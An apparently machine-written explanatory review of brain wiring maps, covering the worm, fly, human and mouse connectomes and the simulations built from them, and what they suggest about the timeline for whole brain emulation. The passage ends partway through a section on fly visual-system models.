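# Brain Wiring Maps from the Worm to the Fly and the Mouse as Evidence on When Whole Brain Emulation Could Arrive

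## The worm: a complete map in 1986 and no complete emulation since

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces what happens inside that brain. Most plans for it begin with a connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. Neurons are the cells that carry a brain's signals, and synapses are the contacts where they pass those signals to one another. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a substance and the next responds to it, while at an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows directly from cell to cell. In 1986 biologists published a connectome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. The worm has since been a test of how close a full map brings researchers to a working copy. An ordinary computer can run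 a model of that size, yet nobody has built one that does everything the worm does.

Whether a model counts as a working copy of a brain depends on the distinction between simulation and emulation, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap for the field and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain when given the same inputs, by any internal means. An emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal causes and effects, down to a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

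An emulation needs the wiring, recordings of the neurons at work, and a model that fits both. The recordings matter because a connectome shows that one neuron contacts another, but not how strongly the first acts on the second, how quickly, or how much input the second needs before it responds. Often it does not show whether the contact excites or inhibits. Modellers call these missing numbers parameters, and they have to measure them, borrow them from other animals, or adjust them until the output looks right. Measurement has lagged behind mapping everywhere. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, which is also their threshold for calling a model "whole brain". The nearest attempts cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system in the worm.

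### How the map was made, and how complete it was

The biologist Sydney Brenner chose the worm in Cambridge in the 1960s. It bred quickly, its genetics were manageable, and it was small enough that someone might describe every synapse. At that time only electron microscopy, which uses electrons instead of light, could show single synapses, and it works on dead tissue, usually cut into very thin slices. Brenner's microscopist, Nichol Thomson, cut worms into sections about 50 nanometres thick, or about 20,000 per millimetre of worm. John White joined in 1969 to have a computer trace the neurons from one section to the next. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts that the computer filled a room, had 64 kilobytes of memory and was never able to do the job. The project took 15 years, and White and the technician Eileen Southgate ended up tracing the neurons by hand. They wrote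 a coloured number on each neuron's outline and copied it from print to print.

White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, worked from about 8,000 prints. They listed the synapses on each cell as they traced it, so every synapse should have appeared twice, and they rechecked any that appeared only once. They found 302 neurons in 118 classes, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, where neurons signal to muscle.

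No single worm had this nervous system. None of the series of sections ran the whole length of an animal, so the group joined overlapping series from several. For the middle of the body they had to use a male, although the map describes the hermaphrodite. (Zanichelli and colleagues also count a larva among the animals in the composite. White and colleagues used the larva as a check and left it out of the published structure.)

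The map immediately helped explain some behaviours. The shapes and contacts of the motor neurons suggested one set for crawling forward, another for crawling backward, and a group of inhibitors for keeping the body undulating. White, John Sulston and Marty Chalfie confirmed those roles by killing the cells with a laser. Sulston and Chalfie also traced the circuit by which a worm backs away from a touch on the head and speeds forward from a touch on the tail. But Emmons adds that the circuits for other behaviours proved much harder to identify. Nine years later, when better maps were available, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) still described the functions of many worm neurons as unknown.

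The 1986 map was incomplete and contained errors. In 2011 *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* pointed out a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, the nerve bundle along the worm's belly. Earlier users of the map had filled this gap by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the others. In 2019 Steven Cook, Scott Emmons and colleagues remapped both sexes, using some new sections and re-examining the old prints. OpenWorm's *Cook et al. 2019*, a summary page by a worm-modelling project, lists the corrections. The 1986 group had crossed the paths of two neurons in the ventral cord and swapped the left and right members of another pair partway along. They had no data on the muscle connections of one set of motor neurons in the smaller side nerves. They had also listed three classes of interneurons, which link other neurons, as motor neurons,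 and three classes of motor neurons as interneurons. Albert Einstein College of Medicine (2019), where the remapping took place, announced the result as the first complete wiring diagram of any animal's nervous system.

Even genetically identical worms differ in their wiring. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, reconstructed the brains of eight such worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. The number of chemical synapses rose from about 1,300 to about 8,000. About 43 percent of the connections between cells were not common to all the animals. These variable connections averaged 1.4 synapses each in adults, against 6.6 for the stable connections, and held only 16 percent of all synapses. A composite map would therefore not be enough to model one particular worm. It may be enough to model a typical worm, though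 nobody knows how much the variable connections matter to behaviour. The eight maps also cover only the brain, and OpenWorm's *Witvliet et al. 2021* notes that the team only partly annotated the gap junctions.

### Attempts to run the worm on a computer

The first models were of movement, beginning with a physical model of the worm's crawling that Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published in 1991. Teams in Oregon and Japan announced more ambitious plans in the late 1990s, but these never got started, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. A group at Hiroshima University got further in 2004 with a model of the circuits that control movement. The group took the neurons and their connections from the map but had no measurements of the electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm respond to a poke on the head as a real one would. The virtual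 worm did little else. In the terms above, this is a simulation, because many other sets of values might have produced the same response.

OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, aimed to simulate the whole animal. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described a modular design that lets contributors replace any part as better data arrive. The project's 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, explains how it joined a model of the neurons to a model of the body moving through fluid or gel. The wiring came from electron microscopy. Researchers had recorded from only a few of the worm's types of ion channel, the proteins in the cell membrane that determine how a neuron reacts electrically, so the modellers inferred the rest from related channels in other species. In the 2018 version, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back, so the virtual worm could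 not sense where it was. It could crawl but could not follow a smell, seek out a preferred temperature or learn. According to the Asterisk essay, whose author is also working on a worm simulation, OpenWorm had made no substantial progress toward a realistic whole-brain model in ten years because it lacked data.

Jimin Kim and Eli Shlizerman at the University of Washington built a model that also sends signals from the body back to the neurons. As Shlizerman and Kim (2019) describe in *Dynamic Worm*, it uses the wiring of 279 neurons, turns neural activity into muscle force and posture, and lets outside forces on the body alter that activity. The model crawled forward and backward and turned. But Kim and Shlizerman (2018), in *Dynamic Worm*, had found that it moved coherently only when they injected current into precise combinations of neurons. A real worm activates such combinations by itself,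 based on what it senses and its internal state.

The most detailed attempt so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024 and Zanichelli and colleagues describe at length. It has 136 neurons, fewer than half the worm's total, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long and given 14 types of ion channel. The modellers checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and assigned parameters to the others according to their function. They did not measure the strengths and signs of the synapses, but used an optimisation procedure to find values that reproduced the activity seen in living worms, without strictly requiring those values to match the transmitters each neuron is known to use. The finished network drives a soft body with 96 muscles and receives sensory input in return, and the virtual worm zigzags toward an attractive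 chemical much as a real one does. Its neurons also rise and fall together in roughly the pattern found in recordings, but the modellers optimised the network to produce that pattern, so the match is weak evidence that the inner workings are right. When they removed synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' branches, the activity broke down and forward movement suffered each time, which shows that the model's activity and movement depend on its wiring but not that the fitted strengths match the worm's own.

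In 2024, Simeon and colleagues took the opposite approach and did not model the biology. They pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict neural activity at each moment from the activity before it. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. From that trend, they estimated that predicting 180 time steps instead of about 20 would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the model would simulate only neural activity, not the worm's body or behaviour.

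More recent work has narrowed its scope. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, covers a core set of the neurons that lie just upstream of the motor neurons and govern forward and backward crawling. The researchers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the responses with measurements from living worms. Without input, the simulated network settled with the forward neurons more active than the reversal neurons, a bias that other researchers had also found in the worm's network. Comparing responses with measurements is a better test than a crawling animation, because a model can crawl without working the way the worm does, but this test wasn't possible until someone had made the measurements.

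### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how activating one neuron affects others in the worm's head. The Princeton team used worms whose neurons carried two added proteins. One made a neuron active when purple light hit it. The other glowed more brightly when a neuron was active. This is the basis of calcium imaging, which can record many living neurons at once but is slower than their signals. Every 30 seconds, the researchers aimed a neuron-sized spot of light at one cell for up to half a second and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each. Together, the recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs there.

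Of those pairs, 1,310, or 6 percent, passed a strict test for a reliable response. For most of the others, the data were too thin to tell whether one neuron influenced the other. Neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart. Yet many pairs with a direct synapse showed no influence, and some pairs that should barely have affected each other, going by the wiring, responded strongly.

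To measure the mismatch, the team built a model from the connectome. They set the strength of each connection from synapse counts, guessed its sign from gene expression, and used standard assumptions for the timing. They then compared the predicted responses with the measured ones on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The score was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When they optimized the strength and sign of every known connection, without adding new ones, agreement improved but stayed poor.

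Some of the missing influence travels outside the synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor, and electron micrographs don't show where they go. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can hardly release them. Fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the remaining responses matched the wiring somewhat better. The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it set off strong responses in several neurons with no direct connection to it, and in the mutants these responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 other pairs that may communicate only in this way, some with responses in under a second. Biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow background influences, but here they acted about as fast as the rest of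 the network.

These results call for caution because the worms were held still, and the added proteins had slowed their crawling to about a fifth of normal speed or less even when they were free. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the poor score may come from the model's assumptions about timing and not from the wiring. The RID result does not depend on the model, though. The team's measured responses also predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm better than either synapse counts or the connectome-based model did.

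White and colleagues, who drew the map, warned in 1986 that some peptide signals probably act at a distance and would leave no trace in their micrographs. Nobody measured how much this mattered until 2023. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

### What the slow progress implies

In 2011 the programmer Jeff Kaufman looked for a working worm emulation, expecting to find one. The wiring map had been available for 25 years, and computers had long been fast enough. He found three projects that had tried to build a complete model. None was finished, and all had gaps filled by guesswork. He concluded that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

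When asked for the reasoning, Kaufman gave some rough arithmetic. Kaufman assumed that emulating the worm would take ten more years, or 35 in all, that this was a hundredth of the discovery and invention needed for a human brain, and that success with the worm would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold. The human brain would then take 35 × 100 ÷ 10, or 350 years, with what Kaufman called very wide error bars. The ten years ended in 2021 without a complete emulation of the worm, so the same arithmetic would now give a later date for the human brain.

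The 35 in this sum has some basis in history, but the 100 is a guess, and the answer changes in proportion to it. If the worm were a tenth of the work, the same sum would give 35 years. The method also assumes that difficulty grows steadily with the size of the brain. But the hard part may be learning how individual neurons and synapses behave, and how to infer that behaviour from a map. In that case, the worm could take up most of the effort, and larger brains might follow fairly soon after it. Kaufman disagreed, pointing out that a worm is transparent and thin and learns little, and that methods that work on it may fail on people.

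The main reply is that for most of those years nobody could have emulated the worm. David Dalrymple, who was then starting a worm project at MIT, told Kaufman that a connectome is like a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left. Finding the components means disturbing living neurons thousands of times and recording the effects, and the tools for that came late. Until the 2010s the usual way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it, which is feasible for about three neurons at once, according to the Asterisk essay. Researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005. Bright calcium indicators and microscopes fast enough to scan a whole worm brain arrived between 2013 and 2015, after Dalrymple had given up. A reliable way to tell which neuron is which in a living worm dates from 2021. The tools were also hard to combine.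 Sharma, Randi and colleagues (2024) explain in *TWISP* that they had to engineer a new strain because the light that makes the usual indicators glow can also activate the neurons.

The worm's body is a further obstacle because it bends and squashes as the worm crawls, and the neurons move with it. In one of the best data sets from freely moving worms, Atanas and colleagues (2023) followed about 150 head neurons, half of the worm's neurons, in some 60 animals. They recorded each animal for 16 minutes at fewer than two images a second.

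Few people were trying to emulate the worm, either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind. The worm data come from many laboratories in different formats, and no organisation exists to collect the data a model would need. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours, but they have published no budget.

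This reply is a strong enough reason to reject the figure of 350 years. Twenty-five years in which a handful of people lacked the necessary instruments are very little evidence of how long the work takes with them, and a fair estimate would start counting somewhere between 2013 and 2023. The worm may also be harder to emulate than its size suggests. Many of its neurons use graded signals instead of the sharp electrical spikes common in other animals, and Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting neuropeptides may suit a very small body better than a large brain.

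But the reply does not support the hope that a map brings an emulation close, because it holds only if the connectome was the smaller part of the task. Progress since the instruments arrived has also been modest. After a decade of good calcium imaging, the most detailed model has 136 neurons, synapses fitted by computer and one behaviour. Even the recordings possible in the worm will not be possible in larger animals such as the mouse, because light gets through only about 750 micrometres of tissue, by the Asterisk essay's estimate. That is enough for a worm, a larval fish or a fly, but far too little for a mouse.

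## The maps of 2023 to 2026: fly larva, adult fly, human fragment, mouse cortex

The labour of tracing neurons held mapping back after 1986. The limit on how deep light can reach does not affect mapping, which uses sliced dead tissue. At the start of 2023, biologists had complete synapse-level maps for only three animals, none with more than several hundred neurons in its brain. By September 2026 they had finished maps of whole fruit fly brains with well over 100,000 neurons. They had also imaged fragments of human and mouse cortex, each about a cubic millimetre, but people have checked only a small part of the tracing in them.

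### How a modern connectome is made

Technicians first fix the brain by soaking it in chemicals that stop decay and hold its structures in place. They stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes stand out under an electron beam, and set it in hard resin. The later steps vary between projects. In MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), which mapped a block of mouse visual cortex, a machine cut the block into 27,972 slices about 40 nanometres thick, only a little thinner than the worm slices of the 1970s (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). The cutting took 12 days, and people watched in shifts around the clock, ready to stop the machine before it lost several slices in a row. Five automated electron microscopes then photographed the slices over about six months, producing two petabytes, or two million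 gigabytes, of images.

Software then combines the photographs into a three-dimensional image. For MICrONS, it stitched about 95 million image tiles into whole slices and aligned each slice with its neighbours. Large folds in the slices were the main cause of later errors. In the next step, called segmentation, a neural network estimates where one cell ends and another begins, and the software follows each cell from slice to slice. Another network finds the synapses and assigns each one to a sending and a receiving cell. Bae and colleagues tested this network on 8,611 hand-marked synapses and estimated that 96 percent of its detections were real and that it found 89 percent of the synapses present.

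The last step is proofreading, because segmentation breaks some neurons into pieces and fuses others together. In the mouse block, it had fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 lumps. A proofreader looks at the shapes in three dimensions, cuts the false joins and attaches the missing pieces. The software traced dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, very well, but it did worse on axons, the thin fibres that carry the output. The more extensive axons needed 100 to 1,000 corrections each. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 corrections a week, so one of these axons can take from a day to two and a half weeks.

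The slices have hardly changed since 1986, but machines now do the cutting, the photography and most of the tracing, and people mainly correct the result.

### Two whole brains: the larva and the adult female fly

The first of the new maps still relied on tracing by hand. In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped the brain of a six-hour-old fruit fly larva from 4,841 slices of its nervous system. Many people traced the neurons on screen with a shared program called CATMAID, and earlier studies had already covered about half of them. The map has 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. The team traced more than 99 percent of the neurons to completion but could link only 75 percent of the synaptic sites to a neuron. Most of the other sites were on small branch fragments that would have taken too much work to trace.

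The two halves of the fly larva's brain mirror each other, and 93 percent of its neurons have a counterpart on the other side. Winding and colleagues compared these pairs to find likely mistakes. More than 95 percent of connections with at least ten synapses appeared on both sides. Most connections of one or two synapses did not, and these made up 66 percent of all connections but only 28 percent of synapses. The team could not tell whether the mismatches were tracing errors or real differences between the halves, so a modeller does not know which of them to copy.

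The main finding was how much signals loop back in the larva's brain. About 41 percent of the brain's neurons received signals from cells further down their own pathways, and some of the densest loops ran through the centre for learning. Signals from the senses could reach every output neuron in three steps or fewer. About a third of the synapses did not run from axon to dendrite, as in the textbook arrangement. Many ran from axon to axon, where one neuron can adjust another's output directly. A model that treats each neuron as a single point leaves this out. The loops are only possible routes for signals, because the analysis ignored whether each connection excites or inhibits, and nobody had tested routes of more than five steps in a living larva.

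The adult fly brain has about 46 times as many neurons as the larva's, so tracing them by hand was no longer practical. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped 139,255 neurons in an adult female using images that another group had released in 2018. Software segmented the images, and the team put the result online as FlyWire, a shared version that any fly researcher could apply to correct. Newcomers practised on a duplicate and had to pass a test before they could edit the shared version. Researchers fixed the neurons they were studying, and professional teams working with Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest. Volunteers also helped, including top players of Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons.

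The whole effort took 3,013,513 edits at an estimated 79 seconds each, or about 33 person-years. An earlier project took 50 person-years to map the "hemibrain", a part of the fly brain with about 20,000 largely intact neurons. Experts rechecked 826 of the FlyWire neurons and changed very little, and the original versions scored 99.2 percent for accuracy by volume.

That score overstates how well the map captures the wiring. The proofreaders followed each neuron's main branches but mostly skipped the fine twigs, which hold most of the sites where neurons receive signals. Software detected about 130 million synapses, but only 54.5 million join two proofread neurons. Raising the share of receiving sites attached to a proofread neuron from 44.7 to 50 percent would require people to check more than 700,000 further fragments, and Dorkenwald and colleagues expect improvement to come from better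 images and software instead. They argue that the map includes nearly all connections of ten or more synapses. However, it undercounts the synapses in those connections and misses some weaker ones.

FlyWire also includes predictions of which neurotransmitter, or signalling chemical, each neuron releases. Another group trained a network on 3,025 neurons with known transmitters, then used it to identify the transmitter at every synapse from the images alone. It was right for 87 percent of individual synapses, and for 94 percent of neurons when it took a majority vote over each neuron's synapses. Modellers can use these predictions to label almost every connection as excitatory or inhibitory, because in the fly acetylcholine usually excites while GABA and glutamate usually inhibit. But if the 6 percent error rate for neurons held across the brain, more than 8,000 neurons would be mislabelled.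 The method also assumes that each neuron releases only one of these transmitters, which is not true of every fly neuron.

Dorkenwald and colleagues write that the connectome "now enables brain simulations", and they list the assumptions behind them. Modellers assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses and infer its sign from the predicted transmitter. Both are rough approximations. In some fly neurons an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, and some inhibition short-circuits other inputs instead of subtracting from them. The map also has no electrical synapses, because the images' resolution was too low to show them. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that later models could use the neurons' full shapes, which FlyWire provides, together with data on ion channels and receptors, which must come from other experiments.

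One fly's map is a fair guide to other flies. When the consortium compared FlyWire with the hemibrain, which came from a different fly, the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agreed. But the principal neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varied a great deal. As with the worm, the map is more useful for modeling a typical animal than for copying a particular one, especially what it has learned.

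### Two fragments: human and mouse cortex

No one has come close to mapping a whole mammalian brain. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* compares the piece, known as H01, to half a grain of rice. It contains about 16,000 neurons, twice as many glia (the brain's supporting cells) and 150 million synapses, and the data fill 1.4 petabytes. The team found a previously undescribed class of neuron and pairs of neurons joined by several synapses.

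A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 litres, so H01 is about one part in 1.2 million. The team had fully proofread only 104 of its neurons, or less than 1 percent. Software can count cells fairly reliably without proofreading, but a reliable list of which neuron contacts which requires it, so most of the wiring in H01 is still uncorrected software output. The team also had no recordings of the neurons' activity.

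MICrONS supplied such recordings for the mouse. In 1979 Francis Crick's example of an impossible request was "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", along with the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues came closer to meeting that request than anyone had before. Their block of tissue measures 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres and contains more than 200,000 cells and about 524 million synapses. It covers part of the primary visual cortex and parts of three neighbouring visual areas.

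Before anyone cut the tissue, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine used calcium imaging to record an estimated 75,909 of its neurons. The mouse was awake on a treadmill with its head held still. It watched clips from films, sports videos and a virtual environment, along with artificial patterns, in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each. The researchers then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute for slicing and electron microscopy. The team used blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks to find the recorded neurons in the electron microscope images. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Software matched about 37,000 and agreed with the experts in 83 percent of the cases both covered.

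In MICrONS, the activity and the wiring come from the same neurons in the same mouse. This is an advantage over the worm study by Randi and colleagues, which compared recordings from one set of animals with wiring from others, so some of the mismatch could have come from differences between individuals.

Researchers used the paired recordings and wiring to study which neurons connect. Earlier, smaller studies had suggested that neurons in the visual cortex tend to connect to others that respond to similar things, a pattern called like-to-like. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), researchers trained a neural network on the recordings until it could predict how each neuron would respond to any video. They used this "digital twin" to work out what each neuron responded to and compared the results with the wiring. To trace the connections, proofreaders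 had completed the axons and dendrites of 85 excitatory neurons within the larger of the block's two parts. The like-to-like pattern held across layers of the cortex and between visual areas.

The twin learned from videos and recordings and contains no wiring, so it is a simulation, not an emulation. It appears to be a good simulation. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) recorded three more mice as they looked at still images. Models trained on the twins' predicted responses to those images and models trained on the real responses gave very similar pictures of what the neurons respond to.

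The like-to-like rule would help someone check a model of mouse cortex, but it supplies few of the numbers needed to build one. The recordings cover only excitatory neurons. The researchers also did not stimulate neurons one at a time, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm, so the data show which neurons respond alike but not how strongly one drives another.

Proofreading is a larger gap. In the larger part, which has about two thirds of the slices, the team has separated 84,035 neurons from one another, but only 1,433 have proofread axons, and not all of those are complete. If every axon there needed 100 to 1,000 corrections, the job would take very roughly 300 to 4,000 person-years at the rates Bae and colleagues report. Automated correction is already reducing that work, and has made more than 164,000 of the first million or so edits. But proofreading cannot restore the fibres cut at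 the edges of the block, so a model of the block would need made-up signals for all the inputs from elsewhere in the brain, whereas a whole fly brain includes its own sensory inputs.

### The male fly, and the maps side by side

FlyWire stops at the neck, so it cuts off the 1,303 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body before they reach the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Researchers could follow a pathway further only by matching neurons to those in another fly's nerve cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in *Cell* in September 2026, maps the brain and nerve cord of one male with the neck intact. The map has 166,691 neurons and lets researchers trace routes from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles. Another team has since published a brain and nerve cord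 map with about 160,000 neurons.

The imaging method differed from that of FlyWire and MICrONS. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* explains that the team divided the tissue into 66 pieces, and the microscopes repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer. Imaging took 13 months with seven microscopes. The images have a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction, while FlyWire's are sharper within a slice but have 40 nanometres between slices. Proofreading took 44 person-years.

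Berg and colleagues used the map mainly to compare the sexes. Cell types that exist in only one sex, or differ in shape between the two, made up 4.8 percent of the male's central brain and 2.4 percent of the female's, concentrated in the higher centres. The comparison also tested the earlier maps. About 97.5 percent of the male's neurons matched a type from another fly, and the team revised the type of only about 4 percent of FlyWire's neurons. The catalogue of fly neurons therefore looks close to settled, but the individual synapses are much less certain. In tests, about 18 percent of the synapses the software detected were false, and it missed about 19 percent of the real ones. Only 40.1 percent of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends.

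The shares of the brain in the table below are by volume, assuming 1.2 million cubic millimetres for a human brain and 500 for a mouse brain. "Proofread" refers to a different amount of work in each row, so the last column lists what people checked.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses detected | Share of the brain | Share proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly larva (Winding and colleagues) | 3,016 | about 548,000 | whole brain | over 99% of neurons traced to completion; 75% of synaptic sites linked to a neuron |
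| Adult female fly (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | 139,255 | about 130 million | whole brain, no nerve cord | main branches of all listed neurons; 42% of synapses join two of them |
| Human cortex, H01 (Shapson-Coe and colleagues) | about 16,000 | about 150 million | 0.00008% | 104 neurons, or 0.7% |
| Mouse cortex, MICrONS (Bae and colleagues) | 84,035 in the larger part | about 524 million in both parts | 0.2% | axons of 1,433 neurons, or 1.7% of those in the larger part |
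| Adult male fly (Berg and colleagues) | 166,691 | about 312 million | whole brain and nerve cord | all listed neurons; 40% of synapses join two of them |

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* described the male fly's map as the largest of any brain by neuron count. No team appears to have finished a zebrafish connectome or published a larger block of mouse brain by December. In 2024, the H01 team named the mouse hippocampal formation, a region important for memory, as its next target, according to *AI Deciphers the Complex Wiring of the Human Brain* on the trade site AZoLifeSciences.

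The US National Institutes of Health has begun a project to map a whole mouse brain, which Dorkenwald and colleagues expect to require an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of images. The MICrONS block required two petabytes, and a mouse brain is about 540 times its size, which also gives just over an exabyte. The five microscopes that imaged the block would need about 270 years to image a whole brain.

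## What happened when the fly's wiring was simulated, 2024 to 2026

The FlyWire map gave modellers the wiring of a whole adult fly brain to simulate. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons from an early version of the map. They activated some of the simulated taste and touch neurons and tracked where the activity spread. An ordinary processor took about five minutes to simulate each second. The results are some of the best evidence that a wiring map can predict what neurons do. They were also the main basis for a company's announcement, two years later, that it had uploaded a fly.

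### One equation for every neuron

Shiu and colleagues treated every cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires when it passes a threshold. Two quantities describe each neuron: its voltage *v*, and *g*, the input still acting on it, both in millivolts (mV). They change over time like this:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

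dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

The resting voltage, v_rest, is −52 mV. When *v* reaches −45 mV the neuron fires, drops back to −52 mV and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, *g* jumps in every neuron it contacts:

jump in g = 0.275 mV × number of synapses × sign

The sign is +1 if the firing neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, based on its predicted transmitter. The 0.275 mV is the same for every synapse and is the only number the researchers tuned. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one feeding motor neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. The other numbers came from the map or from earlier work on flies.

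Suppose neuron A excites neuron C through 100 synapses, and neuron B inhibits C through 50. One spike from A adds 27.5 mV to C's *g*. But *g* fades within milliseconds and the voltage follows it slowly, so C rises only about 4.3 mV, short of the 7 mV it needs to fire. If A fires again 5 milliseconds later, the two inputs overlap and would lift C by 8.4 mV, enough to make it fire. If B fires at the same time as the first of A's two spikes, C peaks at 6.3 mV and stays silent. If B fires alone, C dips by about 2 mV, with no further effect because C was already silent. No neuron in the model fires until something drives it, whereas many neurons in a living brain are active all the time.

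### Checking the predictions in living flies

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the model, MN9 fired more strongly on the opposite side, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis toward food. They then randomly shuffled the existing connection strengths among the connections. MN9 responded in every run with the true wiring, but in one of 100 runs with the shuffled wiring.

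The researchers also tested whether the model used the same neurons as the fly. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make the proboscis move. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. For a broader test, they bred flies in which red light switched on one chosen cell type, and checked whether the proboscis lifted, for 106 cell types in all. The model predicted that 11 would activate MN9, and 10 of those made the flies lift the proboscis. Four of the other 95 also did, though the model predicted they would not activate MN9.

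Some of the predictions were surprising. Earlier work had linked a little-understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, with attraction to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved that way. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch neurons contact the same downstream cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, although the map alone would suggest that both should activate it, and calcium imaging confirmed the prediction. The second group probably has a weaker effect because it also contacts three inhibitory neurons, but Shiu and colleagues had not tested that explanation in flies.

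They report that 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments were correct. These included whether a cell type responds to water and whether silencing it makes a thirsty fly less likely to extend its proboscis. The figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. The light experiment tested 106 of the predictions, one for each cell type, and these were fairly easy to get right because only 14 of the cell types moved the proboscis. Predicting no movement for every cell type would have scored 87 percent, compared with the model's 95. The model scored 84 percent on the other 58 predictions, which is a fairer measure of its accuracy.

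The model also gets some cell types wrong. A cell type named Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis but does nothing in the model. Phantom is inhibitory and probably works by silencing a second inhibitory cell. That second cell is already silent in the model, like neuron C when B fires alone. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model lacks. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm experiments on signalling outside synapses and expect their model to do badly wherever such signals matter.

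### Fitting the unknown numbers by training

Giving every neuron the same properties is the crudest way to fill the gaps in a map. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let the properties differ. They modelled the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared a resting voltage and a speed of response, and connections between the same pair of types shared a strength per synapse. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million in a model without the map. The team searched for their values by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, using no recordings from flies.

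They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the versions correctly sorted all 32 cell types that experimenters had already classed as responding to brightening or to darkening, and identified the fly's known motion detectors. Both the map and the training were necessary. A network with the map but random values in place of trained ones mostly distinguished brightening from darkening correctly but was poor at detecting direction. Predictions of neural activity were also poor when the network was trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect.

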